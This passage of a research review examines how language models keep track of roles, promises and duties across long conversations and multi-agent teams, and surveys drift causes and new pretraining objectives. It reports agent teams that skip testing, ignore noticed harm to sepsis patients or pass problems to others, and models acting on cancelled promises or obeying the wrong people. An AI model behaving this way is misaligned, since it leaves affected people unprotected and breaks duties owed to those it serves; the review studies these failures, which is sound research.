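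To find out what the models were missing, Wei and colleagues added a note to every turn that named the open promise and the person who was owed it. The models then obeyed the wrong people less often, but three of them acted on cancelled promises more often, because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Recording the cancellation in the note reduced this error by more than half in every model that still made it, except Llama. A model can therefore know who is owed something without knowing whether it is still owed, and vice versa.

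A model can also keep such a record itself. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly when it had the policy and kept a ledger of its promises, up from 49% with the policy alone. Without the policy, models often recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, then followed that record.

Wei and colleagues wrote the assistant's promise themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well models track promises they generate. The episodes were also short, with at most 29 steps.

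### When a duty falls between agents

Dividing work among several agents can also leave a duty that belongs to none of them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of models often behaved less ethically than a single model on 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to investigate why.

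In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients. Meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

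Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

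Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. It also recorded whether agents had passed the problem to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each judgement with a quotation. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the program and noticed harm less often than the single agent did, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed.

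Across all five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team did. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the original gap. The researchers did not control which runs included a fix, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

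The next table shows how much various changes improved the safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points across the five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

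The gains from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news were not statistically significant. The chat helped Mythos Preview a lot on sepsis but had no effect on Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety also did not close the gap. Neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager, who could read the files but not edit them. In contrast, the safety lead was one named agent who had to check the complete program and was allowed to change any part of it. The specification seems to work differently, by making each coder's own decisions more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues infer this because it did not lead to more testing or make agents notice more harm.

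The ten consulting tasks ranged from managing waste at a car plant to getting around sanctions. A model graded the ethics of each proposal against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored lower than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and combining the lead with a safety document worked best. For most of the newer models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller even without these additions. The study tested only Claude models.

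These failures are weak evidence that models lose track of their duties. A coder that finished its own module and left the rest alone may have understood its assignment, since nobody had told it to check the whole system. The team could fail because each agent kept closely to its role.

### A test of whose duty it was

There is very little direct evidence that models know who is responsible for what. Most benchmarks score the outcome, which can hide confusion about roles. For example, a count of completed deals would miss buyers who had begun to talk like sellers. Wei and colleagues are an exception, but they infer what a model knows from its behavior and don't compare base models with post-trained ones.

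Suppose the tutor has two duties, the school's rule against giving the answer and its own promise to return to the sign error. The pupil can release it from the promise but not from the rule. For a fuller test, researchers could run the same lesson several times, changing only who tells the tutor to forget one of these duties.

| Who says to drop it | Promise to return to the sign error | Rule against giving the answer |
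|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Keep | Keep |
| The pupil | Drop | Keep |
| A classmate | Keep, or ask the pupil | Keep |
| The school | Not tested | Drop |

The school's power over the promise is debatable, so the test leaves that case out. A tutor that never drops a duty would be right in five of the seven remaining cases, and one that obeys whoever spoke last would be right in four. The researchers should give credit for the pupil's row only if the tutor gets both duties right, to avoid rewarding such habits.

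They should also ask the tutor, in a copy of the conversation, who is supposed to raise the sign error next and whether that still needs doing. Using a copy keeps the question from reminding the tutor in the original. If the tutor answers correctly but never returns to the error, it can identify its responsibility but doesn't act on it. If it returns to the error but says the task was the pupil's, it may only be reacting to another sign mistake. To test a handover, a second model could take over halfway through, with an instruction to keep the previous tutor's promises.

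A base model could take a simpler version that uses probabilities, as Beyer and colleagues' test did. Either the tutor or the pupil says, "I'll go back to that sign error after the fractions." As in the number-guessing game, the speaker label determines who has made the commitment. Once the fractions are done, the researchers measure how probable the model finds it that the tutor's next line, $u$, returns to the error:

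$$\Delta=\log\frac{p(u\mid\text{tutor promised})}{p(u\mid\text{pupil promised})}$$

A positive $\Delta$ would mean that the model gives a higher probability to the tutor returning to the error when the tutor made the promise. The model may only have learned that speakers repeat their own topics, so the researchers would also need lessons in which the tutor or the pupil mentions the error without promising anything. If a promise had a larger effect than a mention after two turns but not after thirty, pretraining would have taught the model to link promises to the people who make them, but not to maintain that link through a lesson.

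## Why roles and goals drift during a conversation

When a student asks for the solution at turn two, the algebra tutor responds with a question, but when the student asks again at turn thirty, it gives the solution. The model's weights haven't changed and the school's instruction is still in its context, so the cause must be the text that has built up since, or how the model uses that text.

Researchers have proposed four causes of drift. The model's attention to its instructions may weaken as the conversation grows. The model may follow the pattern of its own earlier replies. It may misread what the user wants. Or it may revert to a default manner learned in training. Only some of these would be evidence that next-token pretraining fails to give models a stable grasp of roles and purposes.

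### Fading attention

When a Transformer produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight $\alpha$, and the weights add up to one. The share that goes to an instruction of $s$ tokens is

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_{t,i}$$

If an attention head spread its attention evenly across all tokens, a 100-token instruction would get half of it in a 200-token context and 2.5% in a 4,000-token context.

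*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this causes drift, and is also the source of the eight-round figure. Two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an order to reply in French. The researchers then replaced the user's message in each round with a test question and used ordinary code to check, for example, whether the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its prompt.

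The share of attention on the system prompt also fell. It stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention had simply spread evenly over the growing text, the decline would have been steady, so the other speaker's words seem to reduce it more than length does. Kenneth Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together. They measured attention in Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model than the one in which they measured drift.

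The tested copy also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen, and this result doesn't fit the explanation well. Less attention to its own prompt could explain why a model stops replying in French, but not why it starts to sound joyful because its partner was told to be joyful.

Later work tried increasing the attention on purpose. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a constant $b$ to the score of every instruction token before the model turns scores into weights, which changes the instruction's share to

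$$\pi'=\frac{\pi e^{b}}{\pi e^{b}+1-\pi}$$

With $b=2$, a share of 4% becomes 24%. Across 15 tasks, the boost worked at least as well as the other methods tested, though too large a boost made models neglect context they needed. These results show that more attention strengthens an instruction, but not that a loss of attention had weakened it, because the boost could also make up for a different cause.

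Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, trace the fault deeper, to the architecture. They gave models the Stroop test, which asks for the ink colour of words that name other colours. People can suppress the habit of reading the words throughout a long list. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on five words to 57% on ten and 15% on forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words, then fell to 24% on forty. Leins and colleagues cite this work as a possible reason for persona drift. The tutor similarly has to suppress a habit of answering questions.

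These scores are weak evidence that the architecture causes drift. Long lists of coloured words also test a model's vision. Models have also had far more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours, according to PNAS Nexus, so their training could be at fault instead. Even the attention weights depend on what a model has learned. Kenneth Li and colleagues themselves attribute drift to developers training models to continue text or give single good replies, then using them for open-ended dialogue.

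Repeating an instruction just before a reply can stop drift without reversing much of it, so distance from the instruction is only part of the problem. In the study of simulated students with ADHD, symptom scores fell by an average of 5.2 points over four-turn stretches without a reminder and rose by 0.8 over stretches in which the software repeated the full persona. Students who received the full persona repeatedly still ended at about 13 on the 54-point scale, down from 26, while those who received no reminder ended at 7.6. Part of the shortfall arose because each reminder's effect was brief, but the student's earlier, milder replies also stayed in the context, where they could influence the next one.

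### The model's own replies as evidence

In recorded text, what a speaker has said so far strongly predicts what they will say next. A model trained to predict such text should therefore continue as it began, much as the chatty tutor's own replies made the speaker more likely to be an easygoing friend. If this self-conditioning causes drift, the drift comes largely from the prediction objective, although post-training may strengthen or weaken the tendency.

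*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies affect how well it keeps following an instruction. The researchers gave four chat models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families simple instructions, such as to start each response with a certain word. The conversation then ran for up to 50 turns of unrelated questions and answers. In one version, the researchers edited every earlier reply to follow the instruction, and in another they edited every reply to break it. All four models complied most often when the earlier replies followed the instruction and much less often when they broke it, and the edits had a larger effect in longer conversations.

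Fading attention can't explain that gap. The instruction was in the same place in both versions, and the 50-turn histories were almost equally long, at about 4,750 and 4,870 tokens. Length still seems to have had some effect. Gemma 2 27B did better after unedited everyday dialogue than after obedient question-and-answer histories, and Robinette and colleagues suspect this is because the dialogues were shorter.

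Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited conversation histories in tasks harder than starting a reply with "Hello". They used Laban and Hayashi's conversations, in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. They kept the user's recorded messages, replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. In a second version, they repeated the word until it filled as much space as the original reply. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

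| Change to the history | Compared with | Conversations | Change in score (0–1) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All earlier replies replaced | Original result | 2,973 | +0.027 |
| The same, in a smaller sample | Original result | 264 | +0.069 |
| All replaced, at the original length | Original result | 264 | +0.068 |
| All replaced, Qwen3-14B | Fresh run, nothing replaced | 40 | +0.358 |
| One reply replaced, Qwen3-14B | Fresh run, nothing replaced | 40 | +0.085 |

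The second and third rows are further evidence that distance alone doesn't explain the drift, because removing the content of the replies helped equally whether or not the history became shorter. The lengths were matched only approximately, since the researchers counted words rather than tokens. The Qwen3-14B figures are large partly because those 40 conversations had already gone badly. A second attempt at a failed task often succeeds by luck, but the fresh runs control for this.

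The average in the first row is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Replacing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 in tasks that required calls to software functions but lowered them by 0.133 in programming, probably because those replies contained useful drafts. In tasks where answers were simply right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

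Jinnan Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure makes the method look more effective than it is, because each conversation gave it about six chances to succeed. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with its influence (−0.005). The attention that Qwen3-14B paid to a reply also didn't distinguish harmful replies from those that made no difference. Attention weights may therefore be a poor measure of what influences a model, which is also a problem for the fading-attention account.

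Self-conditioning is also an incomplete explanation, because it can't easily start a drift. If the tutor withholds the answer for ten turns, those ten replies are evidence for a strict tutor, and the role should become firmer. Yet when Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested fictional characters, the models played them well at first and less well later. Something else has to produce the first replies that depart from the role. After that, self-conditioning can explain why models have difficulty recovering, as several did when they took over a fund that had already strayed from its goal.

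### A misread request

A model could give a bad first reply because it misunderstands the user. A pupil who types "so 4?" may want the tutor to confirm an answer or to explain the step that led to it. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models handle such ambiguity by assuming what an average user would mean. They consider an early guess a reasonable result of training models to be helpful, since that training tends to penalise evasive replies. On this account, the misunderstanding comes partly from the user's wording and partly from post-training.

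Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. The mediator follows written rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete requests that had succeeded. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't approved the last solution is dissatisfied with it. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task.

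| Model | Complete request | Request in pieces | In pieces, with the mediator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Liu and colleagues report an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the complete request, but their four task scores average 91.1. The mediator recovered between 57% and 62% of the loss. Simple forgetting accounts for little of the loss, since a system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score only to 56.5, and a summary raised it only to 54.7.

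However, the mediator both replaces the user's fragments with a rewritten request and removes the assistant's earlier replies. Self-conditioning predicts that removing the replies would help by itself. But in Laban and Hayashi's study, GPT-4o recovered about 55% of its lost performance when the user repeated every detail in a final message, with all the earlier replies still visible. A complete request therefore seems to help even when the replies remain, though the models and tasks differed.

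The wording itself is a more doubtful cause of the harm. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 trivia questions that need several steps of reasoning into conversational clues. When one message contained all the clues, the largest model in each family kept 94.3% of its original performance, so the rewording alone did little damage. When almost the same words arrived one clue per turn, ten models lost 17% on average. Wording matters more when software uses the user's messages to search for documents. The loss was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far and 16.3% when it used only the latest.

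Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks information the model needs. That may be true with real users, but in these tests the user has supplied every detail by the last turn. The loss also varies between models. On Laban and Hayashi's tasks, Jinnan Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

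Unlike self-conditioning, misreading can explain why a model commits to a wrong answer early on. But it does little to explain drift in the fund managers, whose instructions stated the goal explicitly, or in a vampire character that gradually stops sounding like a vampire.

### Pull towards a default

The vampire character's return to ordinary assistant prose suggests that the model is pulled towards a trained default. Fading attention could also explain this, because a model that no longer attends to its instruction should behave as it would without one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need conversations with no demanding role for the model to drop.

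In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, models discussed 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. In most runs, one speaker had to support a proposal and the other had to oppose it, but in some, both were simply discussants. From the same opening, the models' replies moved towards different regions of an embedding space, called attractors in the study. This happened with or without opposing roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

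Its numerical test of whether the regions are separate is weaker than it looks. The score is the average squared distance between two models' final replies, divided by the spread of one model's own final replies, and a score above 1 is taken as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance includes the spread of both models' replies, so the score can never be below 1. Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2, and half of the models scored less than that.

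The models differed more clearly in manner. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation far more than any other model, and Nemotron agreed with its partner much more than Grok 4.1 did. The models also settled on different opinions in the discussions without sides. This suggests that each model has its own default, rather than one attractor they all share. Post-training is the most likely source of these defaults because the models' pretraining text overlaps so much, but the study did not test base models.

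Defaults also give way to company. When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to its own copy. To measure how far one model moved towards the other, the study computes

$$\alpha_{A|B}=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

where $m_A$ is the embedding of model A's last reply to B, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are those of each model's last reply to its own copy. A value of 0 means that A ended level with its usual place along the line between them, and 1 means that it went as far as B's. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Partners of Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation.

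The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutrality whichever side they were assigned to argue. Some GPT models assigned to oppose the proposal came to favour it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. A return to a default could explain the softening, but it can't explain why a model copies its partner's habits, or Lu and colleagues' finding that models with no assigned role moved away from their default in therapy-like conversations.

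Self-conditioning may also help create the attractors. The study describes conversations in which copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other. Over 90% of these moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One suggested explanation is that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. Ordinary prediction could then amplify a small bias from post-training into a large change.

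### An experiment to separate the causes

Nobody has yet compared these causes in a base model and its post-trained version. OLMo 3 32B, with its releases from several stages of training, would suit the purpose. Researchers would give every version the same forty-turn algebra lessons, as transcripts with the school's instruction at the top. At turns 2 and 40, the pupil would ask for the answer in the same words. From a few hundred sampled replies, the researchers would estimate

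$$w_t=\log\frac{p(\text{withholds the answer at turn }t)}{p(\text{gives the answer at turn }t)}$$

and measure drift as $w_2-w_{40}$.

They would then write three versions of the lesson between those two turns. In the first, all the tutor's replies would follow the school's rule, and in the second, many would break it. In the third, the tutor would say only neutral things, such as which question comes next. These would be better than a repeated "Acknowledged", which a model might start to imitate. They would keep the replies equally long in all three versions and run each version with and without a reminder just before the final request.

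| Cause | Effect of a reminder | Effect of changing earlier replies | Base and post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Restores the role, whatever the earlier replies | Little | Both drift |
| Self-conditioning | Small if earlier replies broke the rule | Large | Both drift after broken replies |
| Misread request | Little | Helps if the old replies contained wrong guesses | Post-trained version drifts more |
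| Pull towards a default | Helps for a while | Drift continues even after obedient replies | Only the post-trained version returns to the Assistant's manner |

To test for misreading, the researchers would also rewrite the pupil's fragments as complete requests and keep the tutor's old replies. The mediator study did not do this.

Robinette and colleagues have already run part of this design. They combined obedient and disobedient histories with an instruction that appeared once, at every turn or never, but they tested only chat models and simple rules about wording and format. The important addition is a base model. If disobedient replies in the history affected it as much as the post-trained version, pretraining alone would be enough to produce self-conditioning. If the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, that stage would be the place to look for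 the cause.

The post-trained version should read each lesson twice, once as a plain transcript and once in its own chat template. Otherwise, a difference between the two models could come from the role labels, which help some models recognise their own replies. A model that recognises its replies might follow them more closely, or might more easily detect that it had broken the rule.

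## Changing what is predicted in pretraining

If such an experiment traced part of the drift to pretraining, developers could change either the pretraining objective or the text. The ordinary loss scores one token at a time, and in the invented algebra lesson only about 0.3% of it depended on the tutor's role. Several newer objectives keep this loss and add to it, training the model to predict further ahead. Developers can remove the added parts of the network after training, so the finished model still writes one token at a time.

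### Several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next $n$ tokens from the same point in the text. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, give the model a shared body and $n$ output heads, one for each distance, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_n=-\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t})$$

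With $n=1$ this is the ordinary loss. Suppose $n$ is 4 and the pupil has just asked, "Is x four?" In ordinary training, the model is given "Try" before it has to predict "it and see". Here it must predict all four words from the question, so a model that predicts a yes or a no gets four words wrong instead of one. From the three positions before that, it must also predict the first three, two and one of these words, so ten terms of the loss depend on the tutor's choice. But the loss has four times as many terms, so ignoring the role adds at most 0.015 nats to the average loss, compared with 0.006 in ordinary training. The actual increase would be smaller, because even a model that has learned the tutor's role can't tell three words early what the pupil will ask.

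Gloeckle and colleagues found that predicting several tokens at once helped most with code and with larger models. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another, while their smallest models did worse than the baseline. The results for ordinary language were weaker. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict two tokens only matched the baseline, and one trained to predict four fell slightly behind. Summaries improved, but the improvement was smaller with more training data.

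Some widely used models were already pretrained this way, including DeepSeek-V3, which predicted one extra token. Its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 still lost more than a third of its score when users revealed a request in pieces. One extra token is evidently not enough, and even four fall far short of the end of a lesson.

### A summary of the text to come

Adding a separate head for every later token soon becomes impractical. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, use a single extra head that predicts a summary of the future. In the simplest version, the summary records which tokens occur in a coming window, in any order:

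$$a_i(t,\tau)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if token } i \text{ occurs in } x_{t+2},\dots,x_{t+\tau}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The head estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary will appear, and the loss penalises wrong estimates. On path-star graphs with two arms and paths of six or eight nodes, models trained with this objective found every path, while next-token and multi-token models failed. Looking up one connection at a time no longer works as a shortcut, because the model must predict all the nodes in the arm before it has seen any of them.

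Real text contains many unpredictable words, and a list of words treats them the same as the others. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict such a list over a window of 100 tokens did no better at maths than a next-token model and worse on school science questions (66.2% against 71.8%). Mahajan and colleagues therefore also tried a learned summary. They trained a second model to read text from right to left, and trained the forward model to match the second model's hidden state after it had read from the end of the text back to $x_{t+2}$. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. In maths and code, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

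| Benchmark | Next-token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Training the reverse model roughly doubled the computation, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from looking ahead. Mahajan and colleagues reply that text is now scarcer than computing power. When they trained on 50 billion tokens repeated 20 times, every objective that looked ahead beat next-token prediction on average. This is encouraging for teaching models about roles, because long conversations in which someone sticks to a stated duty are also scarce.

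However, the reverse model learns by predicting the one token that comes before the text it has read, so it may favour nearby words, as an ordinary model does. At the tutor's first hint, its learned summary might contain a lot of information about the next sentence and very little about turn thirty.

### Predicting the model's own next state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a prediction about the model itself. Let $h_t$ be the final hidden state at position $t$, from which the model computes its probabilities for the next token. A small extra network $f_\psi$ guesses the following hidden state from the present one and the next token:

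$$\hat h_{t+1}=f_\psi(h_t,\,x_{t+1})$$

For a single step ahead, the full loss at each position is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next-token}}+\lambda_h\,\ell\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+1}],\hat h_{t+1}\big)+\lambda_{KL}\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid \hat h_{t+1})\big)$$

The second term measures the distance between the guess and the true state. The third compares the token probabilities the two states produce. The $\lambda$s are weights. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, holds the true state fixed as a target, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by making all its states alike.

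An ordinary Transformer can look up the school's instruction when the pupil asks for the answer, so its hidden state in the middle of a remark about fractions doesn't need to contain the duty, but with the new loss it does. Suppose the state just before "Try" reflects the duty. The small network can predict that state only if the state one token earlier also reflects the duty, and the same holds for each earlier token back to the instruction. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token predictions and the state predictions are exactly right, every hidden state is a belief state.

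In their experiments, next-latent models solved close to 100% of path-star graphs of three shapes, the largest with seven arms of six nodes, and the multi-token models did not. In each case the training unrolled the small network far enough to reach the goal, so these results don't show that one-step training is enough for a distant purpose. Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, gives better evidence. One-step training raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8%, and eight-step training raised it only a little further, to 58.7%.

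Teoh and colleagues also trained models on 2.7 million short children's stories, then used linear probes on the hidden states to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. The next-latent models matched the ordinary model on the next token and gave the best predictions of tokens further ahead. Multi-token training made next-token predictions worse, and its probes' predictions worsened sharply with distance. But 20 tokens is only a sentence or two, and the training sequences were 256 tokens long, compared with 4,000 for the algebra lesson.

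A test with taxi routes in Manhattan is closer to a conversation with a pupil who keeps changing the subject. The models had to complete a route while the researchers replaced 75% of their turns with random legal ones. The next-latent model still produced a valid route 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary model, although both had scored 100% on predicting legal turns. A model trained with multi-token prediction also reached 95%, so the gain isn't specific to belief states.

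The effect on general text was small. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best next-latent version averaged 59.21% on a set of language benchmarks, compared with 58.82% for next-token training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

There is also reason to doubt that such a belief state would keep a tutor to its role. A Transformer uses its final hidden state to choose a token but doesn't pass that state on, and later positions read the layers beneath it. The model therefore has to work out the tutor's duty from the text again at every token, and could still fail to at turn forty. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer models to track five items through 12 reshufflings, then tested them on 36. The Transformer failed on the longer sequences, but the small network, which does pass its state forward, was over 95% accurate. Developers normally discard that network when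 training ends.

### Slower states and longer steps

When the small network guesses many steps ahead, each guess builds on the last and the errors accumulate. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, try to limit this with a second, more abstract state $u_t$, which summarises the last $k$ hidden states. Another small network predicts the abstract state $k$ tokens later in a single jump, without seeing the tokens in between:

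$$\mathcal{L}_u=\ell\big(\mathrm{sg}[u_{t+k}],\,g_\phi(u_t)\big)$$

The full loss has five terms: the three from next-latent prediction, this one, and a next-token loss for an extra head that reads both kinds of state. Shi and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the scores were 8.77% for next-token prediction, 9.21% for multi-token, 10.58% for next-latent and 11.33% for the hierarchical method. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the last gain amounts to little more than one problem. But long-range guesses improved, and in code the token guessed eight tokens ahead matched the main model's choice 34% of the time, up from 23%. The abstract state changes more slowly than the tokens, but still quickly relative to the length of a lesson.

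The most recent controlled comparison suggests some caution about all these methods. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with several objectives. In their own method, the model predicts one of its intermediate states a few tokens ahead. On Countdown, this method reached 56.7% and the best multi-token version 58.9%, against 46.4% for next-token training. The models trained to predict further ahead also more often chose first steps from which the target could still be reached, which is good evidence of planning. But the learned summaries that had worked well at 8 billion parameters became unstable in two of three runs and averaged 34.9%. In programming, all the methods reduced errors such as undefined names and bad syntax, which Czinczoll and colleagues attribute to better local coherence, "not necessarily underlying task understanding".

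*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) used next-latent prediction on text that included a good deal of transcribed speech. In matched models trained on 10 million words, next-latent prediction added 0.83 points on a grammar test. With 100 million words, a next-latent model scored 20.93 on tracking what happens to objects in a text, and a smaller next-token model scored 20.84. During training, however, these models couldn't look back beyond the current utterance, so they couldn't learn anything that carries over between turns. Two others, which could look back over whole documents in later epochs, scored no higher.

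### Labelled speakers and sources

Developers can also change the pretraining text. The experiment most relevant to roles is in *VITA-QinYu* (2026), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model that plays characters in speech. During pretraining, the model received information identifying the user's and the agent's voices. When this information was left out, the finished model's score for consistency with its character fell from 50.34 to 48.6, and its score for conversational ability fell from 75.48 to 73.11. The results are encouraging, but the differences are small, and keeping to a character's manner is different from understanding a role's duties.

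Training on longer conversations with more speakers seems to help a model follow who is who. *MultiTalk* (2026) reports that further training on such conversations raised a 7-billion-parameter speech model's speaker-tracking score from 5.41 to 14.56. The model still scored lower on longer conversations (12.07) than on those under 30 minutes (21.23). With training audio held at 800 hours, training on a random selection of conversations gave slightly better results than training on only the shortest ones (10.39 against 9.55).

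Labeling speakers in the training data is not enough to make a model a competent conversational partner. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens of conversation between children and adults, with every speaker tagged, and concluded that dialogue data alone did not make it communicative. The text consisted of dialogue triplets, which are too short to show a speaker keeping a promise.

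Labels can also describe a whole document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and reached a given level of performance up to 33% faster. Leaving the address off a tenth of the training text raised the average benchmark score from 50.3 to 56.4, apparently because a model trained with addresses on all its text comes to depend on them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels speed up learning. So the label "tutoring transcript" might be too coarse to help, and developers might need one that records whether the tutor was allowed to give answers.

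Such labels could have a drawback. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. A model trained on labelled lessons might follow a stated role well but need more of the conversation to work out what a pupil wants when there is no label.

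### Why a belief state may drop a duty

A belief state keeps whatever helps to predict the text, so it keeps a duty only if the text depends on that duty. Suppose every training lesson opens with a rule on whether the tutor may give answers, but the tutors in the transcripts ignore it. Lessons then continue the same way whether the rule allows answers or forbids them, so an ideal belief state contains no trace of the rule. A better long-range objective would only make the model disregard it more thoroughly. If the rule forbids answers and the recorded tutors follow it at first, but 40% of them give in by turn thirty, the ideal state at turn two includes a 40% chance of giving in by then.

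These objectives can therefore make a model better at predicting what tutors do, but this helps only if the tutors in the text do what they should. Another obstacle is that a token-level loss treats a good paraphrase as an error, as Iyer, Somani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Tokens*. A tutor who should not confirm an answer can decline in many ways, and any wording that declines fulfills the duty.

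One remedy would be to have the model predict a speaker's moves. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains agents in a similar way, including on customer-service tasks with a standing instruction. The training software cuts off a dialogue partway and has the agent list its next few actions. The correct answer is what the agent did next. For a tutor giving a lesson, the moves might be "hint", "check" and "give the answer". But if the tutor in the transcript drifts, the model learns to predict that drift.

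None of the studies of these objectives tested how models handle a role in a long dialogue. In their comparisons with next-token training, the largest models had 13 billion parameters for multi-token prediction, 8 billion for future summaries, 1.3 billion for next-latent prediction and 1 billion for the hierarchical method.

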